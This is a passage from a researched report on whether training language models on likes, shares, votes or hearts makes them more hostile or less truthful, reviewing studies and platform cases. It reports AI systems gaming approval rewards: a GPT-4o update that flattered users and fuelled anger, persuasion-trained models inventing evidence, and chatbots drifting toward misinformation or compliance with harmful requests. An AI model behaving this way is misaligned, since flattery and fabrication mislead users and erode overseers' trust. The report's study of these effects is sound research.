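The exponent also makes the result very sensitive to the estimate used. The next table shows the formula's results for several estimates from earlier in the report, again starting with 5 per cent hostile posts.

| Estimate used as the premium | Premium | Hostile share at β = 0.5 | Hostile share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
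| Hostile Facebook posts by pro-Ukrainian outlets after the invasion | +1% | 5% | 6% |
| Negative Upworthy headlines about out-groups (clicks) | +14% | 6% | 16% |
| Hostile posts, Republican side, after the Trump shooting | +20% | 7% | 25% |
| Hostile posts, Republican side, the week before | +43% | 10% | 65% |
| Out-group words, all American accounts | +67% | 13% | 90% |
| Out-group words, members of Congress | +99% | 17% | 98% |

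The two Republican figures from Marks and colleagues are only a week apart and not reliably different, yet under strong training they give 65 and 25 per cent hostile posts. The interval around the 67 per cent figure, from +40 to +100 per cent, gives 60 to 98 per cent hostile posts. With weak training, every estimate in the table leaves at least four fifths of the posts civil. So the formula can't predict how hostile a particular generator would become, but it shows that training strength matters at least as much as the exact size of the premium.

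### Whose approval the generator is after

The same post can earn a high reward from one audience and a low one from another. A Blue politician's followers are mostly self-selected, so few of them will mind an attack on Gold. A generator rewarded when they share its posts may well learn to attack Gold, and one rewarded for shares by a Gold politician's followers could learn to attack Blue.

Suppose a town newspaper has equal numbers of Blue and Gold readers, who share ordinary posts equally often. Compared with an ordinary post, Blue readers share an attack on Gold 1.67 times as often, and Gold readers share it a tenth as often. On average, the attack gets 11 per cent fewer shares than an ordinary post. With $\beta=0.1$, training would reduce attacks on Gold from 5 to about 1.5 per cent of the output.

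How engineers combine readers' reactions into a reward can matter as much as who the readers are. Imagine an account whose followers all share ordinary posts at the same rate. A third of them share hostile posts five times as often, and the rest never share hostile posts. Hostile posts would get 67 per cent more shares than ordinary ones, since a third of five is 1.67. If the same followers voted on pairs of drafts, the hostile draft would lose by two to one. A follower can't contribute fewer than zero shares, so one who hates a post counts no more against it than one who scrolls past. A vote, or a reward that subtracts blocks and reports, would take their objection into account.

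Simulated readers raise the same problem. El and Zou first gave their readers short biographies, then repeated the experiment using only traits such as age, education and income. Populist language in campaign messages increased with both audiences, but election disinformation increased on average only with the readers who had biographies.

Someone talking privately to a chatbot has no followers to impress, and may rate an answer that praises their own ideas above one that attacks anybody. But flattery can include hostility, since a Blue supporter complaining about Gold may like to hear that Gold voters are fools, and a Gold supporter may like to hear the same about Blue voters. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to echo each user's contempt without favouring either party.

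## What happened when language models were trained on audience approval?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a language model on real shares or reposts and then measured how hostile it became toward a political party. Researchers have trained models on other kinds of approval, including the choices of simulated readers, votes on Reddit, clicks on advertisements, and the hearts and thumbs-up given to chatbots. The results have included more populist campaign speeches and a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. How a model changes seems to depend on who approves, how they show it and what the model is writing.

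(*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) found that news articles became more polarized when a language model rewrote them to be more engaging, but that was the effect of a prompt, not of training on people's reactions.)

### Twenty simulated readers

El and Zou fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each post, the model received a news article and an instruction to get "the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". For each speech, it received the biography of a candidate for Congress and, again, an instruction to be faithful.

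The model wrote two messages about each of 1,024 articles, candidates or products, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated each reader from a short biography. The two biographies printed in the paper describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

In one version of the training, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the message that most readers chose, along with the reasoning it had written before the message. In the other, text feedback, it also learned to predict what each reader thought of the two messages.

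El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. Simulated readers compared each trained model's message with one from the untrained model, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several problems. The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
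| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Figures not in the biography | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Figures not in the news article | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The best-known result of this experiment is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts after training with text feedback. The rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The trained model's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5 per cent of the time, 7.5 points better than chance. The same training also made Llama's posts slightly more popular, with a win rate of 52.4 per cent, but cut its disinformation from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. So the social media results don't show that winning more likes requires more disinformation.

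"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o checked posts only for figures that were not in the source. In the paper's example, a news article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model writes 80. A post that falsely accused Gold of stealing the bridge money would not count as disinformation, as long as it gave no amount.

### More populist campaign speeches

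None of the checks on social media posts measured hostility toward a group. The closest check was the one for populist language in campaign speeches, which looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people".

Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of populist speeches from 26.7 to 30.0 per cent, an increase of 34 speeches in 1,024. The increase is probably real, though small. One difference of that size could be chance, but the rate rose for both models under both training methods. It rose in all four cases again, by 14 to 25 per cent of the starting rate, when El and Zou replaced the readers' biographies with bare demographic profiles. If one round of training had made Qwen's rate match the rate among winning speeches, the rise would mean that a populist speech beat a non-populist one about 58 per cent of the time.

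One example from the paper is much closer to out-group hostility. Before training, a speech for one candidate called him a "defender of our Constitution" and named no enemy. After training, both versions of the model described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This is threat construction, but it contains no rude words, so a filter for them would miss it.

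Both versions contain the same phrase, which suggests that it came from the candidate's biography. If so, the models had learned to pick out the most combative line in the material they were given, rather than to invent an attack on the left.

The example doesn't show how common such attacks became, because a speech can be populist without mentioning the other party. "Fight for the people" might be aimed at banks, at Washington in general or at nobody in particular. GPT-4o's labels for populism agreed with human judgement on 18 of 20 speeches, so they seem reliable, but they don't record whom, if anyone, a speech targets.

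El and Zou tested their results on real people only for sales. They showed product descriptions to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent. The simulated customers had preferred it at nearly the same rate, 55.9 per cent. The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests. It is also weak evidence about politics, because simulated voters could be poor stand-ins for real voters even if simulated shoppers are good stand-ins for real shoppers. El and Zou also point out that real users can notice and punish made-up facts.

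The researchers also tried to train GPT-4o-mini itself through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service rejected the campaign speeches because of their election content but accepted the social media posts. A campaign that trains an open model such as Llama faces no such check.

### Stronger training with a stubborn juror

El and Zou gave each model a single pass through the data, which took an hour or two on one processor. Longer training can have far larger effects, as *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) showed using trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Two Qwen3 models acted as prosecutors and were rewarded for raising a simulated juror's belief that the jury should convict. The prosecutors had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, so another model could identify invented claims.

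The juror who was hardest to persuade began with a 10 per cent belief that the defendant should be convicted. Before training, the smaller model raised that belief by 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86 points, but invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims when the researchers had them sell houses or give nutrition advice, although they had trained only on trials.

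Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so the models could have improved without making things up. But the reward depended only on the shift, and false evidence was among the strategies most closely associated with it. False information appeared in nearly every trial after training with the stubborn juror, compared with 73 per cent of trials after training with a neutral one.

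The courtroom experiment involved no political out-group, and its juror was a language model, but it suggests that the small increase in populist speeches is a poor guide to what months of training on a campaign's results might do. In the trials, penalising misleading strategies while also giving guidance on honest ones produced the best balance between persuasion and honesty.

### Votes from Reddit

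Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, used approval from real people on Reddit, a site of themed communities whose members vote comments up or down. A comment's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. They collected about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities and trained a reward model to predict which comments would score at least 40 per cent as high as the comment they answered. The model's predictions were correct 70.8 per cent of the time.

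They then used its predictions to train six language models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model twice from the same starting point, once to answer ordinary chat prompts and once to reply to Reddit conversations. Only the prompts differed, and the reward came from Reddit votes both times.

To measure toxicity, Scott and Roberts gave the models the beginnings of sentences and scored the continuations for insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. The table shows the results for one model from each family.

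| Toxicity score | Falcon-7B | LLaMA-8B | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| After training with chat prompts | 0.038 | 0.070 | 0.053 |
| After training with Reddit prompts | 0.078 | 0.093 | 0.037 |

With chat prompts, toxicity fell in five of the six models and hardly changed in LLaMA-8B. This is good evidence that a reward based on votes doesn't have to make a model more toxic. With Reddit prompts, toxicity rose in both Falcon models and in LLaMA-8B, and fell in all three Pythia models.

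The Pythia results may be misleading. Before training with Reddit prompts, Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B scored −17.5 and −23.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Afterwards they scored −5.435 and −5.436, although Pythia-1B is about fourteen times the size of Pythia-70M. Such a close match suggests that training had pushed both models toward the same stock output. If so, their low toxicity is weak evidence of what Reddit users like, and the toxicity increases of 15 to 35 per cent in the other three models deserve more attention.

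The same test only partly supports the paper's main warning that training on votes consistently makes models less factual. All six models got worse on TruthfulQA with chat prompts, but the three Pythia models improved with Reddit prompts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly in every run.

Scott and Roberts argue that the votes themselves must favour inaccuracy, because the models trained with chat prompts never saw any text from Reddit. This is plausible, because confident misconceptions can be popular. But they didn't run the same training with an unrelated reward, so some of the loss of truthfulness could come from the training method. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, also found that fine-tuning on Reddit posts made models less truthful without any reward for votes, to about the same extent as fine-tuning on the agents' posts.

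The experiment's one result about groups is that training with chat prompts reduced most of the stereotypes Scott and Roberts tested for, but not racial ones. They suspect that the reward model itself encouraged the racial stereotypes. They did not test political bias.

### A better predictor and a more toxic model

In a further test, Scott and Roberts gave the reward model each comment's community and posting time, which raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 per cent. But when they trained Falcon-1B with this improved reward model, toxicity rose from 0.058 to 0.100, whereas it had fallen to 0.041 with the original.

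They think the new information gave the reward model a shortcut. If a reward model is told that a comment comes from a busy community, it can predict the comment's score without learning much about good writing. Its predictions are then poor guidance for a language model that can change only the writing.

A social media company would want the most accurate predictor it could build, and would have far more data about authors and audiences than these researchers did. If it chose its reward model by the usual test, how well the model predicts engagement, it might pick the one that produces the more toxic generator. The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers tried only two models and the toxicity they report for the other, Pythia-1B, looks like an error. It is −0.018, while all the other toxicity scores are positive.

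### Why the simulated readers and the Reddit votes gave different results

| | El and Zou | Scott and Roberts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of approval | Twenty personas played by GPT-4o-mini | Reddit users, through a model of their votes |
| Form of approval | Choosing one of two messages | Score relative to the comment above |
| Writing task | Speeches, news posts and sales pitches | Chat answers or Reddit replies |
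| Limit on change | One pass through the data, no KL penalty | KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 |
| Measure closest to hostility | Populist phrases | Toxic continuations of a sentence |

The measures alone could explain much of the difference, since the same training could make a model both more populist and less toxic. A warning about the left's assault on the Constitution might get a low toxicity score because it contains no insult or threat, while a crude joke about someone's cooking is toxic but not populist.

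The writing task also matters, because a campaign speech is written against an opponent, while an answer about laundry or spreadsheets gives a model little opportunity to attack anyone. Reddit threads contain more arguments, which may be why toxicity rose in some models only with Reddit prompts.

Votes also differ from shares because an angry reader can subtract a point from a Reddit comment but can't subtract a share from a post. In Törnberg's models of X, Bluesky and Mastodon, described in the previous section, the wording that predicted likes was nearly the opposite of the wording that predicted shares on X. The main version of the Reddit reward model also had no information about which community it was scoring for, so a jibe at Gold that would delight one community and annoy another would get a middling score, as it would in a newspaper with equal numbers of Blue and Gold readers.

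The KL penalty probably held the Reddit-trained models back. Their reward was a probability between 0 and 1. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the formula in the previous section lets the odds of a perfect comment rise by a factor of at most 7.4 relative to the worst possible one. That is far from the 169-fold change in the example of strong training. (The odd Pythia scores suggest that the actual training didn't follow the formula closely.)

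It is harder to say which way the simulated readers biased the result. One model, GPT-4o-mini, played them all, so they may share the same preferences, and El and Zou mention that such an audience may favour writing in the model's own style. GPT-4o-mini is a polite chatbot, so it might respond less favourably to insults than real partisans do. It might also rely on a stereotype of what voters want to hear, which could include talk of fighting for the people.

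To find out which of these differences matter, researchers would have to change them one at a time. For example, they could give two copies of a model the same political stories, train one on predicted shares and the other on predicted likes, and have human raters judge the output of both for hostile framing. Törnberg has already built the reward models, and Marks and colleagues have shown that GPT-4o can label hostility in partisan Facebook posts fairly well, so the experiment wouldn't need new tools.

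### Training on posts that were already popular

A simpler method is to fine-tune a model on the posts that got the most engagement. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with real tweets in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They trained models either on short tweets with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, or on long tweets with none. After further training on general instructions, each model took a multiple-choice personality questionnaire and several safety tests. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B, on a scale from 0 to 100.

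| Score | Original model | Long tweets with no engagement | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (AdvBench test) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

Training on popular tweets made the model less agreeable and more callous than training on ignored ones did. But training on tweets that nobody had liked produced about half as large a rise in psychopathy, so popularity can't explain all of it. Psychopathy also didn't rise steadily with the share of popular tweets. The model trained on an equal mix of the two scored 29.4, lower than the one trained only on ignored tweets.

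The popular tweets were also shorter, at under 30 tokens compared with more than 100. Xing and colleagues found that popularity and length affected different abilities, and that popularity was the better indicator of the overall decline, but the scores in the table come from sets that differ in both popularity and length.

Questionnaire answers are also very different from posts about a political party. The safety result may matter more in practice, because a model that follows harmful instructions more readily would probably be more likely to write a vicious post for a campaign that asked for one.

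Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the most-liked tenth of a set of YouTube comments about climate change, and trained another copy on random comments. For each generated comment, they found the most similar real comment and counted its likes; they didn't post the generated comments themselves. The matched comments averaged 7.25 likes for the model trained on popular comments and 2.20 for the other.

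This method is somewhat circular, since a model trained on popular comments will tend to write similar ones. The researchers didn't measure hostility, but one comparison suggests that the more inflammatory side doesn't always get more likes. A model trained on comments that accept climate change had a higher estimate (3.23) than models trained on denial (1.91) or extreme denial (2.37).

### Clicks on advertisements and emails

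For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta tested the click-trained advertising model described in the previous section with 34,849 American advertisers on Facebook. Some could get suggested wordings from this model, and the others from one that had only learned to imitate good examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* reports that advertisers with the click-trained model got 6.7 per cent more clicks per view, or about 3.3 clicks per 100 views compared with about 3.1.

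This shows that a reward based on past engagement can raise engagement from real people, which the experiments with simulated readers and Reddit votes didn't test. The main results cover clicks and the number of advertisements, not tone or accuracy, so they don't show how the wording changed. Hostile wording was unlikely to be published anyway, because advertisers chose which suggestions to use and a business has little reason to insult some of its customers. A political campaign could use the same method without that commercial reason to avoid hostility.

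The neighbourhood network Nextdoor took a lighter approach, using a reward model trained on users' past behaviour to pick the best of several AI-written email subject lines. According to *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), this raised engagement on the network, which had nearly 85 million users. Without the reward model, language models didn't consistently write more engaging subject lines, even after a lot of work on the prompts. The models were evidently poor at predicting which subject lines would get Nextdoor's users to open an email.

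### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and do so about once per thousand messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict those hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then gave randomly chosen users one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts.

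| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. As the theory in the previous section would predict, training led the chatbot to greatly overproduce a feature associated with approval, in this case friendliness.

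Rewarding a model for engagement can make it less hostile if people use the rewarded reaction to show warmth. A heart is a much clearer signal than a reply, which may express thanks or anger. Meta's researchers chose hearts partly for that reason, and partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

But people seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores even to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell. A chatbot trained on hearts alone might be charming to its users but also more willing to write an attack on Gold voters if a user asked.

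### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public failure of training on approval was an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. The updated model praised users and agreed with them far too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

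OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, so the flattery can't be attributed to the thumbs data alone. OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates these causes.

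A thumbs-up usually comes from the person the model has just answered, so agreeing with that person is an easy way to earn one. Reddit voters are mostly bystanders and have less reason to reward a reply for flattering someone else. In the Reddit experiment, training did reduce agreement with the user in both Falcon models, by more than half on Reddit prompts, but increased it in LLaMA-8B.

Flattery can also mean echoing a user's contempt for someone else. OpenAI mentioned anger, which suggests that something like this happened, but the company gave no figures and didn't say whom users were angry at.

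OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and those users seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went with the users' verdict. A test based on approval is bad at catching a fault that people approve of. If a company trained a generator on shares and it began producing posts that mocked the other party, a trial that counted shares would make the new model look like an improvement.

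## Does AI-written content on real platforms gain from hostility?

Most AI-written posts probably come from ordinary chatbots that nobody has trained on likes or shares. The tone of these posts depends on the chatbot's default style and on what the user asks for. Users can then see which posts spread and make more like them, so this selection could make posts more hostile even if the chatbot is polite by default.

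### Reddit's main political forum after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines how the tone of r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The study uses 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 people. To allow for seasonal patterns, it compares the change between autumn and winter 2022 with the change over the same months a year earlier.

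They measured political slant by matching each comment's phrases to those used in Congress in 2021, where Democrats more often said "gun violence" and Republicans more often said "illegal immigrants". They measured incivility with a classifier's toxicity score and with a hostility score that rises as a comment's words get closer in meaning to "hate".

After the release, liberal-leaning authors wrote slightly more liberal comments and conservative-leaning authors slightly more conservative ones. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, against an average of 0.173 on a scale from 0 to 1, and hostility fell by about 0.004, against an average of 0.504. Wang and colleagues say the fall in toxicity is enough to move a middling comment to the mildest fifth. No reader would notice a difference of 0.002, and it can move a comment that far only because the scores of mild comments are so close together.

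It is also unclear how much of the fall in toxicity came from AI. The shift in slant was largest among people who seldom commented. Their comments also became longer and more predictable, which suggests some of them were using ChatGPT, but their toxicity did not detectably fall. Toxicity fell among the most active tenth of users, whose writing showed little sign of AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments encouraged everyone else to be more polite. Alternatively, tempers may have cooled after the midterm elections of 8 November 2022, which the study's comparison year could not account for because it had no midterms.

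The researchers could not directly tell which comments AI had helped to write, so they ran a detector and labelled the 30 per cent of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. On average, the detector gave a comment only a 28.6 per cent chance of being human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. People must therefore have written many of the "AI-assisted" comments.

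With that caution, the labelled replies tended to move toward the view of the post they answered. In the imaginary town, a Blue supporter who used ChatGPT to answer a Blue post would sound more pro-Blue than usual, and one who used it to answer a Gold post would sound more conciliatory. This fits the tendency to agree with users, which OpenAI had to correct in GPT-4o. It would also explain how a forum could become more divided in opinion without becoming ruder.

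Abuse on r/politics evidently didn't surge in ChatGPT's first three months. The study is weaker evidence about the tone of the AI comments themselves, and the chatbots of early 2023 were very different from today's.

### Models that imitate partisans

Anyone using a chatbot can easily change its tone. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, six models replied to political tweets in place of 1,186 real X users. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, the models rarely wrote toxic replies, compared with about 5 per cent of replies from the real users. When the prompt gave the user's profile and thirty past tweets instead, toxic replies became more common, and Google's models wrote more of them than the real users had.

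The other models wrote toxic tweets no more often than humans did. Nearly all of them still tended to write ruder tweets than the user usually did, but not often rude enough to count as toxic. The models also overused harmless signs of partisanship. For example, the rainbow emoji was nearly twenty times as common in one DeepSeek model's tweets as in the real ones. Some of the extra toxicity may therefore be part of a general exaggeration of how partisans write.

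Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, tested whether people could spot such imitations. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on replies from sixteen Reddit communities, many of them partisan. Sixteen people rated replies to ten comments without knowing whether a human or a model had written each reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, the fine-tuned model's replies scored 3.87 for credibility and the human replies scored 3.71. With so few raters and comments, the difference means little, but the model's replies were good enough to pass as human.

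The original model, without any fine-tuning, wrote the replies rated most provocative, at 4.03 out of 5, when told to write an "engaging, thought-provoking" reply. It scored lower without that instruction. Asking for engagement may therefore be enough to make a chatbot more provocative, but the scale covered both "engaging" and "polarizing", so the raters may only have found the replies livelier.

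### Toxic agents on Chirper

Chirper.ai is a social network like X, except that every user is an AI agent, a language model that chooses what to post, like and follow. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed about 7 million posts and interactions by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. A toxicity classifier flagged at least one post by 9,813 of them, or 31 per cent.

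These agents got more engagement per post than agents with no toxic posts, by a small margin of 0.20 standard deviations. Yet 80 per cent of them got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones.

The two results are compatible because the first compares different agents and the second compares posts by the same agent. Suppose a popular agent averages 12 reactions for its civil posts and gets 11 for its only toxic one. A less popular agent never posts anything toxic and averages 10. The popular agent belongs to the toxic group and averages more reactions than the other agent, although its toxic post got fewer than its civil posts did on average. Frequent posters could easily produce this pattern, since they have more chances both to attract followers and to write something toxic.

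The other 20 per cent got far more engagement on their toxic posts than on their others. Hashemi and Macy suggest that these agents could be "super-spreaders" of toxicity, but chance could produce a similar split. On most social networks, a few posts get a large share of the reactions. If nine of an agent's ten posts get 5 reactions each and the tenth gets 55, the average is 10. A post picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of being below that average and a 10 per cent chance of being far above it. So if many agents wrote only one or two toxic posts, those posts would do worse than the agent's other posts in most cases and much better in a few, even if toxicity made no difference.

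A system trained on the pooled posts might still learn to favour toxicity. Suppose five agents each average 11 reactions for civil posts. For toxic posts, four of them average 10 and the fifth averages 40. Toxic posts then average 16 reactions across the pool, although four of the five agents get fewer reactions from them than from civil posts.

These findings are weak evidence of how people would react. Hashemi and Macy counted likes, comments and views together, and an agent likes a post because software has prompted it to choose from a list of actions, not because it wants to defend a party or impress friends. "Humans" were also a major theme of the toxic posts, often with the hashtag #killallhumans, and none of the agents reading them belongs to that out-group.

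The agents' choices are also sensitive to wording. Hashemi and Macy asked 500 agents whether they would share one of their own toxic posts again. Agents that first had to consider the possible harm were 43 per cent less willing. Chirper's engagement figures may therefore depend heavily on how its designers worded their prompts.

### Grok's replies on X

On X, anyone can tag Grok in a thread and get a public answer. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected 1,098,394 tweets from 182,707 such threads from March to early October 2025. Many of the threads are about politics. For example, users ask Grok to choose between Nigerian presidential candidates or to settle arguments about vaccines or the war in Ukraine.

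The table shows average engagement per tweet. It leaves out the tweet that opened each thread, because opening tweets usually get far more reactions than replies.

| | People | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Some threads are much more popular than others, so the researchers also compared tweets within the same thread. Grok's tweets got 8.3 per cent fewer likes and 37.5 per cent fewer replies than people's in the same thread. This gap in likes is quite small, which suggests that much of the raw difference came from the popularity of the threads.

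Migliarini and colleagues think that Grok's neutral tone limits engagement with its posts, because strong emotion and group identity help posts spread. If they are right, a more partisan Grok would get more engagement. But people may instead see little point in liking a machine's post, and they have no reason to reply to an answer that settles a question.

Comparing Grok's hostile and neutral replies would help to separate these explanations, but Grok wrote very few hostile ones. A classifier flagged 366 replies as toxic, or 0.09 per cent. About half of these were obscene or sexual, and none reached the threshold for a threat or an attack on someone's identity, which is the category closest to out-group hostility. The toxic replies mostly came after a user had asked Grok to play a rude character or had been rude first. A comparison would also have to account for the user's behaviour, because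 threads in which someone tells Grok to swear are unusual. X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers collected them, so the true rate could be higher.

### Pages that keep what spreads

The owner of a Facebook page can select posts much as the campaign office in the first section did, by publishing hundreds of AI-generated posts and asking the chatbot for more like the ones that spread. Over time, this selection changes the page's content.

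An invented example shows how fast this could happen. A page owner publishes 1,000 AI-made posts a month, and 50 of them are hostile. Hostile posts get 43 per cent more shares than others, the figure Marks and colleagues found for Republican-side Facebook posts in early July 2024. Luck and topic make a bigger difference, so about one post in six gets at least 2.7 times the typical number of shares. If the logarithm of shares follows a bell curve, about one of the month's ten most-shared posts will be hostile, roughly twice the number expected by chance. If the owner models the next month's posts on those ten in the same proportions, about 12 per cent will be hostile. After two more rounds, about 45 per cent will be hostile.

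But ten is a small number, so about three times in ten, none of the first month's winners would be hostile, and the owner would copy something else. Two pages that started the same could therefore end up with very different material. If another kind of post, such as a sad story, gets more shares than a hostile one, it will tend to win over many rounds, as the funny posts did in the earlier training example.

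Owners have a financial reason to do this. X pays some creators a share of its revenue according to how many people see their posts. A furious reader counts as much as a delighted one, unless the reader's reaction changes how many others see the post.

Some businesses have evidently chosen to post hostile content. *Hate for profit*, published in November 2025 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, describes a commercial network run from Sri Lanka. The network posted anti-migrant and anti-government messages aimed at Britain, often made with AI and apparently just for profit. It used 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups, with more than 1.6 million followers in total. The most popular post got almost 23,000 shares.

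In May 2026, a BBC investigation found dozens of connected Facebook and Instagram accounts sharing fake AI videos that showed Britain as ruined by immigration and Islam, according to the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026). Someone in Sri Lanka reportedly ran one of the pages, "Great British People", while claiming it was based in Yorkshire. Its video of an elderly man crying over his pension had more than 1.3 million views.

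These cases show that people with no apparent stake in British politics can find a large audience for AI-made hostility. They don't show that hostile posts do better than others, because that would require figures for the posts that failed and for pages that tried something else. It is also hard to tell whether hostility is why a post spread. A viewer might share the video of the crying pensioner purely out of pity, even though the page was using it to turn people against migrants.

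Posts can also evoke pity without presenting an obvious enemy. In *Lies for Clicks*, Starbird (2026), a University of Washington researcher whose team studies online conversation about the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, describes a typical case from her own Facebook feed. A page called Blue Lightning Hoops claimed that a famous coach in her eighties had dementia. Starbird found no evidence for this. The post quoted the coach's "sister", who said the coach was far too young for the illness and blamed head injuries from playing football.

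Starbird thinks the quotation mixes up AI-made basketball posts with AI-made posts about concussion in football. If so, whoever made it was reusing a story from another sport, as an owner who keeps successful formats would. She says "content houses" produce such posts constantly, and she connects them with the "divisive" conversations around the league. But this post mainly appeals to sadness, with perhaps some anger at whoever let the coach get hurt. After a day, it had only 25 reactions, 1 comment and 3 shares on a page with 12,000 followers. Because such posts cost so little to make, a publisher can keep producing them even if many get little engagement.

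X has started to withhold money from some accounts that chase engagement. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X's Nikita Bier announced in July 2026 that users who asked for engagement three or more times would lose their share of revenue and might be suspended. His example was a promise to follow everyone who replies. X uses Grok to find these posts. It also looks for copied posts and credits the views of edited copies to the original uploader. It had found 1.5 million copied posts in the latest payment period.

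Neither rule is about hostility. The post "Your rent doubled. Thank a Gold voter." doesn't ask for a reply, and it isn't a copy if a chatbot has just written it. The rule on copying could even make AI-written posts more attractive, because someone who can no longer earn money from other people's posts can generate new ones at almost no cost.

### AI-made political images and video

The closest thing to a field test is *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025), which collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the federal election. Its detector classified 5.9 per cent of the images as AI-made, and a second model sorted those by apparent purpose. "Defamatory" images mocked or attacked a person or group, "hate" images attacked an identity group, and "fabricated" images imitated real photographs or news. The other categories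 were conspiracy theories, propaganda, harmless political jokes or symbols, and images unrelated to politics.

On X, defamatory and hateful AI images mostly got few views and likes. Harmless and non-political ones did somewhat better. AI images made up 7.9 per cent of the images on X but got only 0.5 per cent of the views, and politically harmful ones got 0.1 per cent.

The view counts are weak evidence that hostility fails to attract an audience, because they also reflect who posted the images. Most people who shared a lot of AI images had small followings, and several of the most active mainly posted defamatory or conspiratorial ones. An attack from an account with 200 followers will get few views even if those followers enjoy it. The researchers did not compare hostile and harmless images from the same accounts, which would have been a better test.

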